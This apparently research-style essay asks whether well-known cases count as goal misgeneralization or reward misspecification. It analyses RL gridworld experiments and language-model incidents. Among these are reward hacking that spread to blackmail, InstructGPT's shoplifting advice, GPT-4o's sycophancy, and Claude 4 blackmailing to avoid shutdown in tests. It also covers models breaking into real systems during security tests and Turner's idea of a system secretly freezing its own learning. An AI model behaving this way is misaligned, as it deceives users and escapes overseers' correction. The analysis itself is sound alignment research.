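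Yudelson and Ivanov told a model during training that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat, hoping that disobeying would make it more broadly misaligned, but it did not. Both of their models could become broadly misaligned, and did so after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general character, perhaps because the tasks required many different tricks. They admit that they may also have trained too little.

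These studies differ in their tasks, training methods and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the learner. Jose and Stastny's documents come closer to isolating it, because the base model and the exploitable problems stayed the same. In both comparisons, though, rewarding a model for cheating taught it to cheat far more reliably than it taught it to blackmail, so the cheating is easier to attribute to the reward than the blackmail is.

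### Choosing a remedy

Developers can often choose a remedy without deciding whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization. If the training records show rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted, correcting the feedback is the natural first step. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, patching the loopholes prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour, whereas changing the prompt did not stop the cheating. Adding more problems with the same loopholes would only have rewarded more cheating.

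Correcting feedback can be expensive or impossible, however, particularly if a model finds tricks that its overseers don't recognize. Changing the prompt is a useful fallback in those cases. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that, according to Anthropic's risk reports, the company used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But developers have to know which behaviour the prompt should address. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (Jose, 2026) found that more complex traits may need quite detailed prompts. If developers have only a general idea of what they want to prevent, a prompt may work no better than some other change to the training signal.

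If every recorded reward was right, designers have no rewards to correct and need to add situations where the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behavior, with the right rewards. The coin team did this by moving some coins. Designers of the model that learned to agree with users would need to include users who make mistakes. If designers cannot stage such situations, they can only change the learner, through its architecture, its earlier training or its prompts.

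Turner argues that rewards late in training may have little effect on an extremely capable system, because a system that did not want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero. He tentatively concludes that designers should concentrate on the early and middle stages, when supervision is also easier. This advice applies both to correcting feedback and to adding situations.

Shah recommends not trying to sort every failure into outer or inner misalignment. He would keep the distinction only as a rough way to organize a plan, and even then would avoid the two terms because they seem to mislead people. He suggests instead discussing the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not. For Jose and Stastny's models, that would mean asking whether the tests rewarded cheating, whether training included situations like the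 office scenarios, and whether the models could find loopholes the developers had missed.

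## Checking the examples with programmed rewards

Seven of the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use a programmatic reward. Researchers published them in 2021 and 2022, using small networks in simulated games, and stated the reward rules precisely enough for a reader to check them. Five questions help to decide whether a demonstration really involves a correct reward:

- What did training optimize, apart from the rewards themselves?
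- Did the agent earn reward in training for anything its designers did not want?
- Does the reward function give a low score to what the agent did in the test?
- Had the designers settled on the intended goal before the test?
- Did training include any distinguishing situations?

What training optimized matters because a training algorithm rarely just adds up rewards. Most use a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, and multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma$ is low enough, an agent does best by taking a small reward now and giving up many later ones. The end of an episode can have a similar effect, because nothing afterwards counts. Some algorithms also reduce an *auxiliary loss*, an extra quantity that helps the network learn useful features. Any of these could make unwanted behaviour optimal under a reward function that looks correct.

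Four of the seven experiments come from Langosco and colleagues, who used the same settings in all four. Their discount factor was 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away kept about 90% of its value. They also rescaled the rewards, which does not change the best behaviour. To make the agents explore, they added a small bonus for varied actions, which does not favour any object or place. Training in these four games therefore optimized something very close to the stated reward.

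### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in each maze, so unlike the CoinRun agent, the agent could not rely on location. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

Nothing was wrong with the training rewards, since the agent earned them only for reaching the yellow line. The difficulty is in scoring the test. A reward for reaching the yellow line extends to the test mazes in at least three ways:

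- If the designers want yellow things, the agent chose correctly 89% of the time.
- If they want lines, it chose correctly at most 11% of the time.
- If they want only yellow lines, the test contains nothing of value. The agent scores zero, but so would any other agent.

Langosco and colleagues make their verdict conditional on the agent being meant to collect lines, and say that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be necessary to *specify* the intended behaviour outside training. But if that behaviour still needs specifying, the agent cannot yet have departed from it. If they had written before the test that a line of any colour would do, this would have been an ordinary case like CoinRun.

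Later work also casts doubt on whether the agent had learned to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels. In an idealized image, pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels, while pure red is bright only in the red one. An agent that looked for the goal in the green channel would therefore find the yellow gem and miss the red line, whereas an agent that used the red channel would detect both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary.

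They also found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, and that some seeds produced agents that behaved very unusually in the test. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, report consistent behaviour across several seeds in their experiments. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who trains a thousand agents is much more likely to see the exceptions. But if the choice of channel is arbitrary, the 89% is weak evidence of what agents in general will prefer.

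These findings do not resolve the question about the reward. All the agents trained on yellow lines, and if the designers had wanted lines of any colour, some agents would have satisfied them by luck. Because nobody had specified which objects counted, we cannot tell whether the original agent pursued the wrong goal.

### Keys and Chests

In *Keys and Chests*, an agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it reaches and using one key to open each chest. It earns reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in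 the top right corner of the screen.

One can show that training contained no distinguishing situation, whatever the agent did there. Let $c$ be the number of closed chests and $k$ the number of keys, both those in the maze and those the agent is carrying. Picking up a key changes neither number, and opening a chest reduces both by one, so $c - k$ stays the same for the whole episode. In a training maze that starts with $n$ keys and $2n$ chests,

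$$c - k = 2n - n = n > 0,$$

so there are always more chests than keys. Every key can open a chest, and an agent that wants keys for their own sake has no spare ones to waste time on. In a test maze with $n$ chests and $2n$ keys, the difference is $-n$, and there are $n$ spare keys from start to finish.

The reward function applies to the test mazes without any new decision, because opening a chest means the same thing there. It is less clear how much reward the agent loses by collecting spare keys. If it eventually opens every chest, the spare keys don't reduce its undiscounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's value by about 10%. The loss is serious only when the agent leaves chests closed, as it did when it tried to reach the keys in its inventory.

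Langosco and colleagues report that average reward was much lower in testing than in training, which suggests that serious losses were common. The comparison is fair if an agent can open the same number of chests in both kinds of maze, which it can if the numbers of keys and chests are simply swapped. The agent that chased its inventory also misjudged what it could reach, so incompetence partly explains that loss.

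Keys and Chests is free of misspecification. The intended goal is clear because the idea for the game comes from a 2019 forum post, written before anyone in the group had trained an agent on it, and opening chests was always what earned the reward. In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* built its own grid-world version and found that ordinary training led to the same kind of failure. However, an agent that merely takes a detour for spare keys does little harm.

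### Whether it pays to cut down the last tree

*Tree Gridworld* requires the most care, because the unwanted behaviour earns reward at the moment it happens. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it 1 point for each tree it chopped. New trees grow at random, and they grow faster when more trees are standing. If there are $n$ trees and $n$ is below 10, the chance of a new one at each step is

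$$r(n) = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \cdot \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

Putting numbers into the formula shows how much depends on the last tree.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 6 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of this grid, without episodes or resets. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so most copies had their full ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, and then it cut down every tree in most copies. It got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end it usually kept between six and nine standing. Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other random seeds.

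Shah and colleagues call the intended goal chopping trees sustainably and the misgeneralized goal chopping them as fast as possible. But if the discount factor were low enough, chopping as fast as possible would maximize the training objective, making this an example of misspecification. They do not state a discount factor for this game, but they say they used the same training loss as for their CoinRun agent, which took its settings from earlier experiments on Atari games. *V-MPO* (2019), the paper that introduced the training algorithm, reports that those experiments used a discount factor of 0.997 for agents that learned one game and 0.99 for agents that learned many.

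A rough calculation shows what these values imply. Suppose one tree is left and the agent is standing next to it. If the agent chops it, it gets 1 point now and then almost nothing, since the next tree is a million steps away on average. If it leaves the tree alone, another one appears after about 12 steps, at an average distance of about seven squares. By always sparing one tree, the agent can therefore chop another roughly every 18 steps, which is worth

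$$\gamma^{18} + \gamma^{36} + \gamma^{54} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{18}}{1-\gamma^{18}}.$$

Always sparing one tree is worth about 18 points if $\gamma = 0.997$ and about 5 points if $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 1 point for chopping the last tree. The two options are equal when $\gamma^{18} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, or $\gamma \approx 0.962$. Sparing only one tree is not the best policy, because the forest can grow from one tree back to nine in about 46 steps, and new trees then appear more than three times as fast. So unless Shah and colleagues used a much lower discount factor than either of the Atari values, chopping the last tree was a mistake under their training objective.

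The lack of episodes matters too. If the game had ended at a known step, the best policy under the reward function would have been to cut down every tree just before the end.

The agent received 1 point for chopping the last tree, which its designers did not want it to chop, but this does not make the reward incorrect. In reinforcement learning, each reward does not have to judge the latest action. CoinRun, for example, gives zero reward for each step towards the coin, even though those steps are useful. The total reward over time has to be right, and it is much lower for an agent that destroys the forest.

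The reward function is therefore very probably sound, but it is less clear that the agent had learned the wrong *goal*, because it was still learning. Until just before the collapse, it had been so bad at chopping that getting faster had always increased its reward, and it had little experience of scarce trees. The agent could be described as wanting to chop as fast as possible, or as not yet knowing that bare land stays bare. Once a copy of the environment lost all its trees, the agent could learn little more from it. Even if all 256 copies were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 4,000 steps. This slow regrowth helps to explain why the recovery took so long, and it is consistent with either description.

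Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal, which they interpret to mean that it could learn the goal quickly with a little extra training. They list the relevant capability as chopping trees at a given speed. But sustainable chopping also requires knowing when to slow down, and the agent may not have had that skill at the time of the collapse. This is a stronger reason than the reward to doubt that Tree Gridworld is an example of a misgeneralized goal.

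### Following a partner that gets everything wrong

Shah and colleagues took the agent that visits coloured spheres from another DeepMind project. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could pick up a task by watching another player and continue after that player had gone. In their simulated 3D world, the agent has to visit a set of spheres in a hidden order, which changes from episode to episode and works in either direction. The first sphere always gives 1 point. After that, the next correct sphere adds 1 point and an incorrect one subtracts 1 point. With five spheres, an agent that guesses an order at random is right only one time in 12, so it can score better by following an expert. During training, the expert was a scripted bot that knew the order, and it vanished and reappeared so that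 the agent had to remember what it had seen.

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an *anti-expert*, which always goes to an incorrect sphere, and tested the agent in 100 procedurally generated worlds with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert, losing points as it went, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

Under this reward function, the agent earns a point for the first sphere it visits, whichever that is. After that, following the anti-expert only loses points, so the agent would do better to stand still, whatever the discount factor. Before the test, Bhoopchand and colleagues had also checked the reward for loopholes by having a bot repeat loops that left out some of the spheres. In a game with five spheres, loops of two, three and four spheres averaged 1.2, 8.3 and 12.6 points, compared with 23.5 for the full loop.

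Training did not optimize reward alone, however. At each step the network also had to predict where its partner was, and training reduced the error. If $p_t$ is the partner's true position relative to the agent and $\hat{p}_t$ is the prediction, the combined loss was

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + 10\, \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_1,$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the part that teaches the agent to earn reward. The designers called the second term an *attention loss*, because it made the agent pay attention to its partner. They gave it ten times the weight of the first after finding that a higher weight made the agent more responsive to the expert. Without this term, the agent treated other players as background noise and failed to solve the task at all.

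If the specification includes everything that training minimizes, it includes the attention loss, but this does not make the specification wrong. The attention loss rewards the network for predicting where the partner is, not for going there. An agent that watched the anti-expert closely and visited the spheres in the correct order would do well on both terms. Walking away might make the partner harder to see behind an obstacle, but the algorithm credits actions only with the points they lead to, not with better predictions. The attention loss changes which features the network learns, and so which strategies it learns easily. The extra grids that marked the dish for the mice similarly made the wrong goal easier to learn without rewarding it.

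The choice of training tasks probably did more to produce the failure. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent relied on the expert with the quantity

$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present only for the first half. The formula gives a value near 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that can only follow, and near 1 for one that follows and then remembers.

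In a small, flat world of fixed difficulty, the agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order for itself by trying spheres and using the rewards to test its guesses. Its score kept rising during this last phase, while $CT$ fell back towards 0. Bhoopchand and colleagues found the phase interesting but deliberately avoided it afterwards, because they wanted to study learning from others. In the main experiment, an algorithm made the tasks harder when $CT$ rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, so that relying on the expert remained worthwhile. Testing guesses against the rewards is roughly what one would want an agent to do when its partner is an anti-expert, but the designers chose tasks that kept the agent from learning to do this.

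It is therefore fair to ask whether the original team intended the agent to find the right spheres or to imitate the expert. Shah and colleagues list navigating to rewarding places as the intended goal and imitation as the misgeneralized one. The original team did want imitation, but only as a means to a higher score. *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), a later version of the work, defines cultural transmission by how far the agent can improve its score while the expert is present and after it leaves. Copying a wrong path lowers the score. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already listed the behaviour as a limitation in 2022 and called it "objective misgeneralisation". They thought it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and suggested training it with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones.

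One of their tests gives the best evidence that the agent's goal, not its knowledge, was at fault. The bot demonstrated a correct path for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it. When the bot instead disappeared after a correct demonstration, the agent continued along the correct path from memory. So the agent could remember a path that had earned it points, but it left such a path to stay with the bot. The reward function was correct and the attention loss did not reward this behaviour, so the example involves no misspecification. It is also the only one of the seven examples that researchers came across in a system built for another purpose.

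### Verdicts on the seven experiments

CoinRun passes every check on its reward. The game gave its points for the coin before anyone moved it, and the same rule gives zero to an agent that runs past the coin. The maze with the cheese in the corner passes for the same reasons. Agents still relied on the cheese's usual location even when it varied within a region around the corner during training, so some of them, unlike the CoinRun agents, had received correct rewards in situations that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reproduced the failure in a separate grid world in 2025.

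In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, while the test lasted 200. The shorter episodes did not make it optimal to collect shields, which would have meant the objective was at fault. In a grid without monsters, an apple is worth a point and a shield is worth nothing at either episode length, and the discount factor does not change which is better. An agent that prefers shields there is making a mistake under its own training objective, although the agents showed this preference only to some extent.

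These verdicts concern the reward function and anything else that training optimized. Anyone who also counts the training situations as part of the specification would reject CoinRun, the standard corner maze, Keys and Chests and the sphere-visiting agent as examples of correct specification, because pursuing the proxy goal worked about as well as pursuing the intended one throughout training.

| Experiment | Verdict | Reason |
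|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Free of misspecification | The same rule rewards the coin wherever it is, and the agent scores zero when it runs past |
| Maze with cheese in the corner | Free of misspecification | The same rule rewards the cheese wherever it is, and some agents failed despite distinguishing situations in training |
| Maze with two objects | Undecidable | Neither test object is a yellow line, and nobody had said whether lines or yellow things counted |
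| Keys and Chests | Free of misspecification | Keys never earn reward, and spare keys never occurred in training; some of the failures cost little |
| Monster Gridworld | Free of misspecification | Without monsters, shields are worthless over any length of episode |
| Tree Gridworld | Doubtful | Cutting down the last tree loses reward unless the unstated discount factor was below about 0.96, but the agent may simply not have finished learning |
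| Cultural Transmission (coloured spheres) | Free of misspecification | Following the anti-expert loses points, and the attention loss rewards predicting the partner's position, not following it |

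## Checking the examples with human feedback, labels or prompts

When a system learns from human feedback, labelled pictures or examples in a prompt, there is no reward code to read. The checks that work for games then need a substitute for that code, which could be the labels, the instructions the labellers followed, or the designers' written aims, and these do not always agree.

### Advice on shoplifting

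OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow users' instructions and to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Yet when a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gives a paragraph of practical advice, including bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3 responds to the same question only with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. Training made the model much better at answering questions, and in this case that made its response harmful.

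Shah and colleagues list this as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" earned as much reward as the intended goal. But they also note that OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so the labellers may have preferred advice on stealing to a refusal, in which case the reward was misspecified. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* presents the case as speculative and attributes the conjecture to Shah and colleagues.

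The labelling instructions support the second explanation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they prioritized helpfulness in training because not doing so required difficult design decisions that they left for later. In the final evaluations, they asked labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". They also say they allowed the model to produce harmful answers on request, partly because harm depends on context; toxic text, for instance, can help train a filter. If the labellers rewarded advice on stealing, they were following their instructions, and OpenAI knew that those instructions differed from its ultimate aim.

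There is also some evidence for the first explanation. Labellers could flag an output for harmful advice and other faults. Ouyang and colleagues report differences between models on a few of these flags, and say the others came up too rarely to show any. Harmful requests were therefore probably uncommon. But both explanations could be true if training included only a few such requests and labellers rewarded the model for complying with them.

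In a private message to Shah and colleagues, one of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear. But with InstructGPT's training method, noisy labels do not necessarily produce noisy behaviour.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's responses to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. The language model was then trained by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's outputs as rewards.

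Suppose that a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer the advice on stealing to a refusal. With enough comparisons, the reward model's best estimate of the difference between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The last stage also penalizes the language model for departing from what it learned by imitation. If $\pi_0$ is the policy after imitation, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and these are the only two possible answers, the best policy satisfies

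$$\frac{\pi(\text{advice})}{\pi(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{advice})}{\pi_0(\text{refusal})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

(This ignores a further term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve skills from pretraining.) For illustration, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the imitating model gives each answer half the time. If 60% of labellers prefer the advice, the best policy gives it about 98% of the time; if 40% do, about 2%. So a narrow majority can determine the behaviour almost completely, and knowing that the rewards were noisy is not enough to tell which answer they favoured. If labellers split evenly, the reward favours neither answer, and the model keeps the behaviour it learned from the demonstrations.

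If labellers had never ranked answers to harmful questions, the reward model's scores for those answers could have been as arbitrary as the reward for lava in Alice's classifier. The language model would then have received faulty rewards even though every human label was right. For the language model, the reward model's failure to generalize would count as misspecification.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that two of InstructGPT's milder faults had different sources. When someone asks what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model hedges and says there is no way to predict it accurately. They think this arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, which would make it a fault in the feedback. When someone asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offers several theories. They attribute this to a shortage of training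 prompts with false premises, which would make it a fault in coverage. The advice on stealing could have either source, and the following records would help to decide:

- the number of prompts at each stage that asked for help with something harmful
- the answers that contractors wrote for those prompts
- the labellers' choices when they had both a harmful answer and a refusal to rank
- the reward model's scores for both kinds of answer during reinforcement learning

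The failure was goal misgeneralization if the labellers and the reward model consistently preferred refusals, and misspecification if they preferred the advice. If no harmful question came up in training, the rewards actually given were correct, but a stricter verdict requires guessing what the labellers would have preferred, and their instructions suggest they would have preferred the advice. Outsiders cannot decide the case without records of which questions came up and which answers were preferred.

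### Redundant questions about arithmetic

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model. They prompted it with ten short dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as $q + f$. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

Gopher then had to continue new dialogues of the same kind. It generally asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it asked a redundant question when there were none. When the user asked it to evaluate $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user told it that 6 was 6.

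At least three rules fit the ten examples: ask about each unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask about each unknown but always ask at least one question. Gopher's behaviour matches the third. When it had to evaluate $-1 + g$, it asked only about $g$, so it was not simply confusing numbers with unknowns.

There was no reward here, and Gopher's parameters did not change, so one has to choose what counts as the specification. If it is the ten examples, they were all correct but left the goal undetermined, as the standard CoinRun levels did. But the prompt began with a description of a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the values of any unknowns, and gives the result when it has them all. An expression without unknowns meets that condition from the start. If the description is part of the specification, it covered the case in which Gopher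 failed unambiguously.

Like a reward function's code, the description covers cases outside the examples. But Gopher had the description in its input, so it is harder to blame the failure on missing information.

However, Gopher had learned to predict text, not to obey descriptions. After ten dialogues in which the computer begins with a question, another question is a reasonable prediction. "What's 6?" may therefore have been a mistake by the standard of the people who wrote the prompt, but not by that of Gopher's training. Nothing in the prompt was wrong, so the example is free of misspecification on either reading of "specification". But it only weakly supports a claim about correct training *rewards*, because nobody had trained Gopher on this task.

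### Rulers, hospitals and snow

Image classifiers learn from labeled pictures, and Shah and colleagues reinterpret several well-known failures of these systems as goal misgeneralization. One skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another was more likely to report pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. A third, meant to tell wolves from huskies, called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the picture.

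The labels in these cases were correct, since a picture of a wolf in snow is a picture of a wolf. The problem was which pictures the researchers had collected, so whether the specification was correct depends on whether it includes the choice of training data, as with CoinRun.

The three failures are less alike than this suggests. The researchers who trained the wolf classifier deliberately included only wolves with snow in the picture, so that snow identified the wolves as well as the animals themselves did. The labels therefore did not favour either rule, and inductive bias decided between them. (The researchers chose the pictures to produce this fault, so "detect wolves" was the intended goal only in a notional sense.)

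In the X-ray system, the labels probably favoured using the hospital. Suppose that 40% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 5% at hospital B, and that a certain shadow on the lung is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The chance that a patient with this shadow has pneumonia is then

$$\frac{0.40 \times 4}{0.40 \times 4 + 0.60} \approx 73\% \text{ at A}, \qquad \frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95} \approx 17\% \text{ at B}.$$

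A classifier that ignored the hospital would make worse predictions on the training data, but one that uses it becomes less accurate when the link between hospital and illness changes. If the classifier recognizes hospital A by its X-ray machine, and hospital B later buys that machine, the classifier will give B's patients a 73% chance of illness when the true figure is 17%. Labels that favour the proxy, as in D'Amour and colleagues' example of ink marks on skin, are not underspecified, so this failure does not fit Shah and colleagues' diagnosis. The ruler may be a similar case. If doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them, a ruler is evidence of cancer even after a close look at the lesion.

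Shah and colleagues include a fourth system, which other researchers trained to predict criminality from photographs of faces. They say they do not endorse such research and cite critics who suspected the system was detecting smiles. If faces do not reveal who is a criminal, no classifier is capable of achieving the intended goal, so the example does not meet their definition whether or not the labels were right.

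### Developers who examined their own training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to the training rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

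A total reward can come to favour flattery in this way without any change in the signals that make it up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply wins when

$$2w > 1-w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

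OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the update, so the intended goal was clear. If the combined reward favoured flattery, it was misspecified. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change "may have played a part", and gave no figures for how the rewards had scored sycophantic answers. Its tests before release provide little evidence, because none tracked sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users showed mainly that they liked the model.

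OpenAI's later investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), did examine the rewards directly. Over several versions, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

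OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward designed to encourage a playful style. It compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher. OpenAI had not intended this, so the reward was misspecified for Nerdy responses.

But the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. Mentions of creatures rose there by nearly the same proportion. That part of the problem was a failure of generalization, though a verbal habit barely counts as a goal. Developers reuse model outputs as examples for later models to imitate, so unwanted generalization in one model could become faulty training data for the next. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

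The rival company Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Claude 4, a family of models that sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations: safety training accidentally encouraged the blackmail, the behavior generalized from other training, or safety training failed to cover such situations. The researchers now think the third is largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat-based training, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the chats never required the tools.

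This is fairly good evidence that coverage mattered, but it comes from retraining models, not from searching the original rewards. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning was not the cause, because further reinforcement learning made their experimental models better behaved. But that experiment used environments aimed at harmlessness, so we can infer little from it about whether other environments, such as those for coding, had encouraged the blackmail.

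Broader coverage would also have needed better feedback. Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Claude's training, which scores answers in place of human judges, to select good responses to similar dilemmas. Training on those responses worked worse than training on responses selected by another language model. They attribute this to the preference model's poor calibration in such situations. So the rewards Claude received may well have been right, even though their source was unreliable in the situations that training left out.

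### Noise, conflicting instructions and missing records

The verdicts below treat the specification as the feedback, labels or prompt, leaving aside the choice of training situations.

| Example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's advice on stealing | Undecidable from public records | Labellers may have rewarded such answers, and nobody outside OpenAI can check |
| Gopher's redundant questions | Free of misspecification | The examples and the description were correct, but there was no training reward |
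| Wolves and huskies | Free of misspecification | The labels were correct and fitted both rules |
| X-rays and skin lesions | Free of misspecification | The labels were correct, though the choice of images may have favoured the proxy |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Probably misspecified | OpenAI thinks the combined rewards favoured agreeable answers, but published no figures |
| Goblins in Nerdy responses | Misspecified | An audit found that the reward favoured them |
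| Goblins elsewhere | Mixed | The habit spread beyond the faulty reward, then entered later training data |
| Claude 4's blackmail | Probably free of misspecification | Retraining experiments point to missing situations, but do not exclude faulty rewards elsewhere |

Human feedback rarely meets even the weakest standard of correctness, which is that every delivered reward is right. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their training labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and for reasons of cost only one person labelled most comparisons. Suppose each labeller independently picks the majority's answer with the same probability $q$ on every comparison. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $q \approx 0.84$. On these assumptions, about one label in six goes against the majority. Such feedback can be called correct only on average, and an average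 over all topics can hide a consistent error about a rare one, such as requests for help with crimes.

The majority may also be the wrong standard. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, labellers from that group should perhaps count for more. Their labellers had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what a user wanted. When instructions conflict, as they did for InstructGPT, a label that is right by the rules the labeller followed can still be wrong by the designers' final aim. Designers who use human feedback can leave such conflicts to the labellers, but in a game they have to resolve them before training starts, because the code must return a single number.

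Public records would help, but they might not settle every case. In 2026, Anthropic investigated why its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One contributing fault was that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. Anthropic looked for the origin of this bias in its models and training data back to Claude 4. It found the same biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Anthropic could not identify a definitive cause, even with its own records.
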